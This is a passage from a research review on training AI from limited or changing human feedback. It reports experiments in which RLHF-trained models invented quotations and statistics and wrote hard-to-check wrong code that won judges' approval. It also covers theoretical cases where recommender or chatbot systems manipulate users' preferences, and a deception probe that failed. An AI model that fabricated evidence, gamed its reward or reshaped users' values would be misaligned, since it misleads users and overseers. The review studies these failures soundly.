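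Random noise is also easier to correct than a blind spot. In another of their examples, two outcomes are worth −1 and 2 points, and two-thirds of the time the rater receives the correct signal about which one occurred. A rater who allows for this error rate expects 0 points after one signal and 1 point after the other. The noise shrinks the difference from 3 points to 1, and developers who know the error rate can multiply by 3 to recover the true difference.

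### A small test

Lang and colleagues tried belief-aware training on four versions of the installation examples in which ordinary training chooses the wrong action. An artificial rater supplied the choices, and the training procedure used that rater's exact beliefs. The penalty for hidden failures or verbose logs was 1 point.

| Package | Chance of success | Rater's reading of silence | Ordinary training | Belief-aware training | Best action |
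|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% sure of a quiet success | Skip | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% sure of a quiet success | Verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Belief-aware training found the best action in three of the four cases. The theory predicts both NumPy successes but not the CUDA success, because ambiguity remains in the CUDA case. Lang and colleagues attribute that result to luck.

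Because the correction changes only the training, the rater in the second CUDA case still rates the agent that stops 5.4 points too low. Developers who used the method would therefore have to trust their model of the raters over the ratings, and release a policy that their raters mark down.

### How the correction can go wrong

Training on some feedback-compatible goals gives worse results than making no correction. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, and the numbers here are added for illustration. Actions a and b look the same to the rater and are both worth 0, while c looks different and is worth 1. Ordinary training correctly picks c, since confusing a with b does no harm. But if the rater thinks a and b are equally likely, a goal that values a at 3 and b at −3 fits the ratings just as well, because those values average to 0. Training on that goal picks a instead of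 c. A belief-aware method therefore needs another rule for choosing among compatible goals, or for acting cautiously when they favor different actions, and the theorem does not provide one.

Errors in the belief model are a separate risk. Theorem 5.4 shows that small errors do limited damage if there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most a small amount $\rho$, then

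$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \le \rho \cdot \|G\| \cdot Q$$

where the double bars measure size and $Q$ depends on the true belief matrix and the structure of the task. The same bound applies to the estimated value of every policy, so training cannot find a policy whose value the inferred goal misjudges by more than this.

The bound is reassuring only if $Q$ is modest, and $Q$ becomes large when the rater's beliefs barely distinguish between two goals. In the NumPy example, if the rater is 90% confident that silence means success but the developers assume 80%, they infer that a quiet success is worth 6.6 points instead of 6, and training still picks the right action. If the rater is 10% confident and the developers assume 20%, they infer 3.5 points. Quiet installation then appears to be worth 1.75 points on average, against 2.5 for verbose logging, so the agent goes back to producing unwanted logs.

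### Beliefs about features

In their 2025 follow-up, Lang and Forré replace the belief matrix with beliefs about features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security hole. Each output $\xi$ has true feature strengths $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$, where $\omega$ stands for a feature. A rater who sees the observation $o$ believes in feature strengths $\epsilon_\omega(o)$, which may be different. The same weights $R(\omega)$ turn both into values:

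$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R(\omega) \qquad\qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega)$$

The ratings reveal $G_{\mathcal{O}}$, the value the rater perceives. Developers who know the believed strengths can try to solve for the weights, then apply those weights to the true strengths to get $G$. The same method applies to raters who see everything but lack the skill to judge it, such as someone reading a difficult mathematical proof.

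Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. They prove that a model is complete if the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum, taken over the available observations, of the features the rater believes are present.

In one example, a rater judges code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. If the rater never notices a vulnerability, the ratings contain no information about its weight, and a goal that rewards vulnerabilities is feedback-compatible. Adding one program with a vulnerability that the rater does notice removes the ambiguity. If the rater gives 2 points to a program that seems merely valid and −3 to one that is valid but visibly vulnerable, the weight of a vulnerability must be −5. If the first program contained a vulnerability that the rater missed, developers can then correct its score from 2 to −3.

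The rater therefore doesn't have to catch every flaw, but must recognise each kind at least some of the time. The method relies on the rater for values but needs another source for facts, so the developers must know that the first program was vulnerable.

### Building a belief model in practice

Nobody can list all the features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute belief model is good enough. A substitute "covers" the true belief model if it can represent every combination of true and perceived values that the true model can. If it is also complete, developers can infer the right return function without identifying the rater's features. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Knowledge about what people value can reduce that ambiguity. In a small simulated world with a hand and a button, it disappears once developers assume that the rater doesn't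 care which way round the scene is.

Their practical proposal takes the features from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. Research on such models suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple linear patterns in their internal activity. The procedure has three steps:

1. Show each observation to a version of the model that understands it as the rater would, and record the internal activity.
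2. Fit a linear function that predicts the ratings from this activity.
3. Apply that function to the activity of the full model as it reads the complete record of what happened, and use the result as the reward.

The first step is easiest when the rater lacks only information, not skill. The same reward model can then be used throughout, and the procedure is almost ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only what the rater saw during its own training and the full record afterwards.

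When the rater also lacks skill, the model has to reproduce the rater's misunderstandings. Lang and Forré suggest instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a copy saved earlier in training, when it was less capable. They call the assumption that such a model can be built the "most precarious" one in the proposal. An instruction may change what a model writes without changing how it represents the facts internally, and other researchers have found cases where internal activity indicates the truth while the output is false. An early copy's weaknesses may differ from those of a hurried person.

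The follow-up is entirely theoretical and leaves experiments to later work. The four cases are simulated, so neither paper shows that the correction works on real people's ratings.

### Beliefs that change during training

Developers cannot infer the belief model from the ratings alone. In the NumPy example, a rating of 1.5 points for a silent log could come from a rater who is 10% confident of a quiet success worth 6 points, or from one who is 50% confident of a success worth 2 points. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a person's values and way of choosing cannot be learned together without further assumptions, and beliefs raise the same difficulty. Developers would need to gather separate evidence, for example by asking raters what they think the agent did. They might need to do this for each rater, since beliefs can differ.

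These beliefs may also become outdated, because they depend partly on the policy, which training changes. Suppose raters are 90% confident that silence means success, but their confidence drops to 10% when they learn that agents have been skipping the work. Their rating of the silent log falls from 5.5 points to 1.5. Developers who still assume 90% will conclude that a quiet success is worth about 1.6 points instead of 6, and the next round of training will favour verbose logging. The robustness theorem offers little protection against this, because the change in beliefs is large.

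In offline training, the belief model only has to describe what raters believed when they gave their ratings. In online training, developers would have to measure those beliefs again each round, while the policy keeps changing what raters have reason to expect. Li and colleagues find a similar gap in research on deceptive agents, which mostly assesses fixed models and reveals little about how deception adapts to repeated training against an evaluator.

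Even an accurate, current model of what raters think happened would leave out their mistakes about what will happen next, which *RLHS* treats as a separate problem. A user may know exactly which product a chatbot recommended and still misjudge how the purchase will turn out. Giving raters more information about the model's actions reduces the need to model their beliefs, but it does not by itself correct such a forecast.

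## Theory: a rater whose preferences can be changed

In the analyses so far, the rater can hold false beliefs but has fixed values. However, someone who talks to a chatbot every day may come to want different things, partly because of the chatbot. Developers who train on that person's ratings then have to decide whether the system should serve the earlier preferences or the later ones.

Carroll and colleagues built a framework for this problem called the Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). Their opening example is Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore her earlier request and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that pleases her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice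 would end up truly satisfied, but in a way that might have horrified her at the start.

### A family of reward functions

An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds a set $\Theta$ of possible cognitive states of the person and gives each its own reward function:

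$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

The transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and the person together, so one action can change both. The reward $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is how much a person in state $\theta$ values a step. It also covers steps that happen while the person is in a different state, so people can have views now about how a system should treat them after they have changed.

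In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob gives 10 points to a step without conspiracy theories and −100 to a step with them. Converted Bob gives −100 and 100. Over three steps, starting with ordinary Bob, the totals are:

| What the system does | By ordinary Bob's standards | By converted Bob's standards | By Bob's standards at each step |
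|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Shows conspiracy theories every time | −300 | 300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The same three steps are worth −300 by Bob's earlier standards and 300 by his later ones. No policy is best by both sets of standards. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

The rewards and transitions in Bob's case also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Diana does not want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with ordinary Bob and want the system to leave him alone, but might want it to nudge Diana. A rule that looks only at the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

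### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what the system would do under each one to Bob, Diana and a third person, Derek, whose case is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it.

| Objective | Standards that count | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each step | Influence | Leave alone |
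| Final reward | The person's own at the end | Influence | Push towards poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's own at the start | Leave alone | Push towards poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leave alone | Push towards poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's own at each step, with influence forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone |
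| Myopic reward | The person's current ones, for the next step only | Leave alone | Push towards poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Real-time reward sounds fair, since the person living through each moment gets to judge it. But it rewards influence whenever the changed person is enough easier to please. Over $H$ steps, converting Bob pays if

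$$-100 + 100(H - 1) > 10H$$

which holds from three steps on. If ordinary Bob objected ten times as strongly, conversion would still pay from 13 steps on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for deterministic settings with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the changed person's long-run average score can be higher than any the unchanged person would give, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal.

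Under the objective, influencing a person can score higher than inaction even if the person prefers inaction both before and after their preferences change. In another example, the person gives inaction 5 points and influence 0 before the change, then gives inaction 25 and influence 20 after it. Over three steps, constant inaction earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

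Final reward restricts the system even less, because the person's earlier objections don't affect the score. After a single step, converting Bob scores higher than not converting him, by 100 points to 10.

Initial reward removes the incentive to make people easier to please, but it can lock them into their original preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he drifts away. Initial reward can also favor changing someone, as with Derek, whose original ambition can only be met by turning him into a person who regrets it. Natural shifts reward uses the standards people would have developed without the system. This reduces the first problem, but the system no longer helps people improve beyond what those standards favor, and it still leads Derek into poetry.

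Constrained real-time reward is too restrictive because it rules out all influence. In most of the examples, it permits only inaction or the system's default behaviour.

Myopic reward gives a system no incentive to change people now for the sake of later reward, but it still rewards some influence that works immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and leaves the user disillusioned afterwards, which a system looking only one step ahead doesn't take into account. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of training on conversational ratings and pairwise comparisons, which it says may miss slow effects such as the loss of skills. With a longer horizon, a system can take such effects into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also lets a system discover slower strategies, such as encouraging addiction.

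Privileged reward works well if developers choose the right standards. One candidate is what the person would want if they were better informed and thinking more clearly, but nobody can collect ratings from this hypothetical version of them.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every reachable version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction:

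$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is expected total reward by the standards of $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one for which any other passing policy that is better for one version of the person is worse for another. The rule lets a system help Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, because every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, but it does not let a system nudge Diana. Versions that few people would want to consult also have a veto, so the system may not do something that helps ordinary Bob if converted Bob would object.

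### What existing training methods reward

Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods already optimise these objectives implicitly, and that doing so may systematically reward questionable influence. A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks resembles real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because the annotator judges the answer only after all of it has had its effect. If the whole answer counts as one step, RLHF resembles myopic reward.

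Developers could also learn a user's preferences once and then train a chatbot to satisfy them over long simulated conversations. This would resemble initial reward. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot trained this way encourages Charlie's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them at the start, even if he would later have questioned them.

These matches are loose. Carroll and colleagues concede that treating every word as a chance to change the annotator's preferences stretches the idea. They also assume that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes, that people in the same state change in the same way, and that training covers enough of these states. Without those assumptions, the reward model learns a blend of many people's preferences at many moments. They regard this blend as a kind of privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose, and see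 little reason to expect it to balance those preferences well.

It also matters who does the rating. When annotators judge conversations between a model and a separate user, training directly rewards influence on the annotators. The user is affected only if the behavior that influences annotators also influences the user.

The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they do not show how often real training produces such strategies or how far it can move people's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides some evidence that values can move, reporting that shifts in people's moral judgments after short conversations persisted for 14 days. Carroll and colleagues also assume that developers know every reward function and how it changes. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the dilemma remains even with perfect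 knowledge.

### Misled raters and changed raters

Suppose Diana gives her AI trainer a thumbs up because it told her she burned 600 calories, when she burned 200. In the notation of the earlier sections, her rating reflects $(\mathbf{B} \cdot G)(\vec{o})$, the value of what she believes happened, which differs from the true value $G(\vec{s})$. Now suppose she knows exactly what happened and gives a thumbs up because she has come to enjoy running. Her rating correctly reflects $G_{\theta'}(\vec{s})$, the value of what happened by her current standards, whereas last month it would have reflected $G_{\theta}(\vec{s})$.

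A misled rater's values stay the same but her ratings misrepresent them, whereas a rater whose values have changed rates accurately by her new ones. Telling Diana the true calorie count would correct her rating if she had been misled, but would not alter it if her values had changed. Better logs and belief models therefore help only with misled raters. A belief model assumes that the same values produced all the ratings, so it cannot represent a change in values.

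In many real cases, beliefs and preferences change together. Bob adopts false beliefs when he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and his new tastes may depend on them. A DR-MDP can include both beliefs and preferences in $\theta$, but then deceiving Diana counts as changing her reward function. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to call a pure change of belief a change of reward, but they point out that current reward learning does not separate the two. They mention the option of judging every step as the person would if their beliefs were correct.

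*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preferences that change because people learn something from preferences that change through drift, choice or personal transformation. When the change comes from learning, a system can aim for what the person would want if fully informed. When it comes from one of the other causes, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information does not settle which should count.

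Both kinds of change can happen together. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that long relationships with AI companions can shift people's goals as well as their judgments of whether the AI meets those goals. A rater may also give a different rating on a different day without either kind of change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises this problem for moral judgments and recommends following the same people over time to find out whether their views have really changed.

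### Teaching changes people too

Teachers, doctors and friends change what people want, and people often go to them for that reason. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how a person's standards would have developed if the system had done nothing, though that baseline is hard to specify. By this definition, a tutor that gets a bored student interested in chemistry influences the student, just as the other system influences Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and say that influence may be the main reason to build a tutoring or therapy chatbot. A theory that treated all influence as suspect would condemn education along with manipulation. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems also should not block legitimate changes in people's values.

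One reply is to let the person decide. Carroll and colleagues cite a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can itself produce that approval, and suggested requiring approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long series of actions. It protects Bob, but it also stops the tutor if the bored student would rather not have the lesson.

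Another approach is to ask people how they want to change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible change from manipulation and stresses that people have preferences about their own preferences. This could explain why Bob and Diana seem so different. Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she wanted to become someone who exercises, and Bob never asked for anything similar. A DR-MDP can express such wishes only indirectly, and the wishes can conflict over time, as Alice's did when she withdrew her request to be refused fast food.

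Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the aim of avoiding influence, which they consider natural and inevitable. They criticise ParetoUD as so conservative that it would often recommend inaction, and propose limiting influence instead. Their model tracks beliefs and preferences separately, so it can tell a misled person from a changed one. It measures influence as the distance between the preferences expected under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

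$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

This distance must never exceed a set maximum, and its total over time must also stay below a limit. The baseline can vary with the setting. In education it might be a human tutor, so an AI tutor would be allowed to change a student about as much as a good teacher would. Under further constraints, the system must not worsen factual errors that shape the person's preferences, and the person must not regret the outcome too much.

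The budget limits how far someone's preferences can move, whether the change is good or bad, so it could rule out a large improvement and allow a small corruption. The regret test might catch some bad changes, but it uses the person's final preferences, so a thorough enough manipulation would pass. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the budget and the baseline open. They also acknowledge that comparing a system against no intervention is a poor guide in cases such as addiction, where leaving existing preferences alone can do harm.

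Limits for each person can also miss effects on a whole population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to many. It cites earlier work in which a system that learned from the results of its own recommendations made users more alike and served them less well.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, classifies a change in a user's position by how it came about. A user who reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values counts as having learned, even if their position has changed. This rule protects ordinary education better than ParetoUD does. But it still relies partly on how the person feels afterwards, and Bob, once converted, might feel that his new values are his own.

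## Experiments with human judges: did RLHF teach models to convince?

In theory, training on the ratings of people with a limited view can favour a policy that looks better than it is. Wen and colleagues tested whether real language models learn to do this, and whether real people are fooled, in a widely cited experiment published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained two small language models with RLHF, then paid people to judge answers from before and after the training.

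Wen and colleagues were looking for what they call "U-sophistry" (U for "unintended"), in which training makes a model better at persuading people it is right, although nobody intended this. Earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training it to write flawed code in response to a hidden trigger. They call this "I-sophistry", for "intended". They wanted to know whether standard training would also produce misleading models, and much of the later dispute is about whether their training was standard.

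### Two tasks with known answers

To compare approval with correctness, the researchers needed tasks whose true answers they could look up. One was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

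Both models had about seven billion parameters. Llama-2-7B answered the reading questions, and Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote the programs. Each model first learned to imitate example answers, then trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for the last stage of RLHF. Wen and colleagues used three different rewards:

- **Task-specific reward model (reading).** This model learned from 8,525 examples to predict whether people would judge an argued answer to be right. The people whose verdicts it imitated had worked without a time limit.
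- **General reward model (reading).** This one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.
- **Two easy tests (programming).** There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

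The programming rule imitated people fairly well. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. True correctness correlated less strongly with human verdicts, at 0.49.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading task, and 10 students with Python experience judged the programming task. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and used a training phase to drop those who were careless, cheated, or agreed blindly with the model. Reading judges saw the question, the passage and the answer with its argument, and had three minutes to decide. Programming judges had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. The judges didn't know which version of the model had written an answer.

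These judges did not supply the training signal, so any trick that fooled them had carried over from training on the reward. But their view was limited, because they could not read several thousand words in three minutes.

### More approval without more right answers

RLHF made the judges approve more answers in all three experiments, while correctness hardly improved.

| Experiment | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
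|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 per experiment, so that they could compare the versions on the same questions. The paper's summary gives the increases in this rate as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. Gizmodo reported that people were "24 percent more likely" to approve a wrong answer after RLHF. The relative increases were much larger, at 59% with the task-specific reward model, 50% with the general one and 62% for programs.

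The judges' error rate is the sum of wrong-but-accepted and right-but-rejected answers, and the gap between approval and correctness is the first minus the second. Changes in the error rate and the gap therefore determine how much each kind of mistake grew. If correctness had stayed exactly level, wrong-but-accepted programs would have risen by about 14 points and right-but-rejected programs would have hardly changed. Relative to the model before RLHF, this is almost entirely deceptive inflation. Under the same assumption, with the task-specific reward model, wrong-but-accepted answers would have risen by about 11 points and right-but-rejected ones by about 5, so RLHF also made right answers harder to recognise.

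The error rate rose for most judges, so a few gullible ones do not explain the result. It rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers. All three increases were statistically significant, though the programming result only barely was, with a p-value of 0.049.

The judges tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. Reading judges used the full three minutes for both versions. Programming judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

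The judges' stated confidence is weaker evidence. After RLHF, reading judges more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer, while programming judges mostly said 75%. But a programming judge earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one, against $4 and $2 at 75%. A judge who was only guessing would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues set the payments this way to discourage judges from answering "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence figures as probabilities. The verdicts are more reliable, because judges always earned more on average by choosing the one they thought more likely.

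### How wrong answers won approval

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. One question was about what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, and both versions chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. The earlier version gave a loose, general explanation. The trained version produced what looked like quotations about economic studies, with researchers' names, dates and sums in the billions. The judge accepted the trained version's answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

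In other cases, the trained version picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. It also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending option A and ended by defending option B, which revealed the mistake. The earlier version also made cruder errors about cause and effect, which judges often caught.

In programming, wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while those from the trained version could pass all of the three to five tests a judge usually wrote. The trained version's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to check by reading. Judges often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained version wrote less of it.

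On one problem, about rearranging a list of ones and minus ones, the models before and after RLHF both wrote incorrect programs. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was in a short, clearly named function where a judge could easily find it. The trained model's program passed only 26.8%. It used nested loops and no helper functions, so the judge relied on writing tests, and the program passed all of them.

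Training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, so their success on other easy tests is not very surprising. The tangled code is harder to explain, since the reward did not depend on readability.

### A truthful reward and a failed detector

Reinforcement learning might make answers more convincing whatever the reward is. To check, Wen and colleagues trained both models again with true correctness as the reward. A reading answer earned a reward only if it chose the right option, and a program only if it passed every test. Judges then assessed answers to 160 of the original 250 questions per task.

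This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. Judges on the reading task often chose "unsure", because the model had no incentive to explain its answers well. Judges on the programming task became more confident, and their confidence was better calibrated. The control suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more convincing.

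The researchers also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. An earlier probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger, scoring 99.3% on a measure where 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues adapted the method, tried many settings, and found that it did little better than chance on the models they had trained with RLHF.

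They conclude that detectors tested on deliberately misleading models may fail on models that become misleading by accident. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent's internal activity may differ when the trigger appears, while a model that misleads by accident may give a detector no internal sign that its answer is wrong.

### The missing story

The experiment looked different after Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They had planned to extend the work. When they trained the reading model against the general reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found.

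They also found that in each run, the trained model settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. They had not known that the starting model, released by Wen and colleagues, already answered B in 88.5% of cases. A judge looking at one answer could not have spotted this pattern, but counting the answers revealed it immediately.

Chandna and colleagues traced the oddity to the training code, which cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can process 4,096. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. With the full story, it chose the right answer 95% and 92% of the time, respectively, so it was a reasonable judge.

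The reward models had even less information. During training, each received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the story, so neither could check whether a quotation was real. The policy usually had to guess, so the reward model could judge the guess only by how plausible the argument sounded. Inventing convincing evidence was one of the few ways the policy could raise its score.

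Chandna and colleagues regard these as major bugs and say the paper never mentions them. The second claim is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists what each model received in training, and the story is not on the list. But the main text does not mention this, and a reader would naturally assume that a model answering questions about a story had read it.

The control run complicates the critique a little. Wen and colleagues report that the control policy, trained on true correctness, became more accurate, though it should have had little room to improve if most stories were unanswerable. It presumably learned from the minority of answerable questions, or from clues in the options.

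### What changed in the corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the whole story available to both the policy and the reward model. This required a model that could handle longer texts, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy had to reason before naming an answer, and the reward model's instructions described a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified.

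Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose with accuracy, so the reward hacking had disappeared. According to an appendix, accuracy rose from 36% to 70% during training. The 36% is below chance, presumably because the model sometimes ran out of space before naming an answer.

The corrected run changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues tried another version. They kept the new model and prompts, but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect, but the reward hacking did not come back.

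The missing stories therefore explain why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but do not by themselves explain the reward hacking. The new model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, and Chandna and colleagues did not test them separately. The marking of quotations may have contributed. If it worked as the prompts describe, it gave the reward model some information about the story even when the story was hidden, and reduced the reward for invented quotations. Chandna and colleagues' summary attributes the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing information, but this run does not support so strong a claim. They also conclude, more cautiously, that a result is fragile if it disappears with a new model or slightly different prompts.

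Chandna and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that reward rises while accuracy falls. By that definition, a policy that kept guessing but learned to argue better for its guesses would not count. Yet Wen and colleagues reported something close to that behavior, with approval rising while correctness stayed roughly level. Only human judges could show whether the arguments became more convincing, and the re-examination did not include any.

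The same gap affects the corrected run, because 28% of its answers were still wrong and nobody measured how many of them people would accept. If people accepted 70% of them, as in the original study with the general reward model, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and accepted. Before training, with 51% of answers wrong and people accepting 47% of those, the figure would have been about 24%. So the model could have become much more convincing when wrong and still have misled people less often overall.

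Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the reading model with the task-specific reward model either, though they see no reason why doing so would avoid the same problem. Each run used eight high-end processors for about three days, which strained an academic budget.

They examined the programming code but did not repeat the training. Between 30% and 35% of problem descriptions were too long for the policy's input limit and lost their endings. Programs were limited to 384 tokens, and some sample solutions were longer. The limit on program length might have pushed the policy towards dense code, which would help explain why the judges found its programs hard to read.

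### Were the flaws part of the design?

An earlier version of the critique, which Chandna and colleagues (2025) posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's group. In it, the group says the flaws in the reward were deliberate and calls the work a "model organism", a system built to show a particular failure so that researchers can study it. The group had not told the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded deception. It argues that a flawed reward does not make the resulting behaviour intended, since every reward model trained on human preferences has flaws.

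The group defends hiding the story from the reward model by arguing that people with limited time cannot check a long text for every answer, so a reward model without the text imitates real supervision. It defends shortening the stories by pointing out that popular training software, including the library used in the experiment, commonly cuts long inputs. Leading laboratories may be able to afford longer inputs, but many other companies may not. The group accepts that people can disagree about where to draw the line, because intent is "a spectrum".

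Chandna and colleagues answer that judges in the research that inspired this design had other help. Some heard two sides debate, and a tool checked whether quotations were genuine, but the reward models in this experiment had neither kind of help.

The reply gives a better defense of hiding the story from the reward model than of shortening it for the model answering the questions. Real raters often approve work without checking its sources, and reward models trained on their ratings learn to do the same. But a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document normally lets it read the whole document. The paper had also presented its setup as standard, which is a different claim from calling it a model organism.

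The reading experiments are still informative as a case of partial observability. A reward model that never sees the story cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so it has to give both the same score. According to the theory, training under these conditions should favour appearances. However, the theory assumes a policy with access to what really happened. Here the policy usually lacked the right answer, so its behaviour was closer to bluffing than to hiding the truth. Persuasion learned against such a reward model also worked on human judges who had the story in front of them, at least when they had only three minutes. They accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

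That does not show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model both have access to the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that products trained on user feedback have already done so. They question how often training on annotators' judgments produces the same result, and think the reported effects are probably much too large.

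The programming result has held up better in the dispute. The policy was given the full problem in about two-thirds of cases, and the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off inputs and outputs explained most of the effect. But the result rests on ten judges and a reward that the researchers wrote by hand, based on watching how people check programs. The policy learned to satisfy that shallow check, and experienced programmers who had ten minutes and wrote their own tests then accepted some of its wrong programs.

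## Experiments on what persuasive and agreeable outputs do to people

Wen and colleagues recorded whether judges accepted wrong answers, but not how those answers affected them afterwards. Other researchers have measured participants' opinions and intentions after they talked to a chatbot, and some also asked participants to rate it. In those studies, the same person provides both a rating of the chatbot and evidence of its influence on them.

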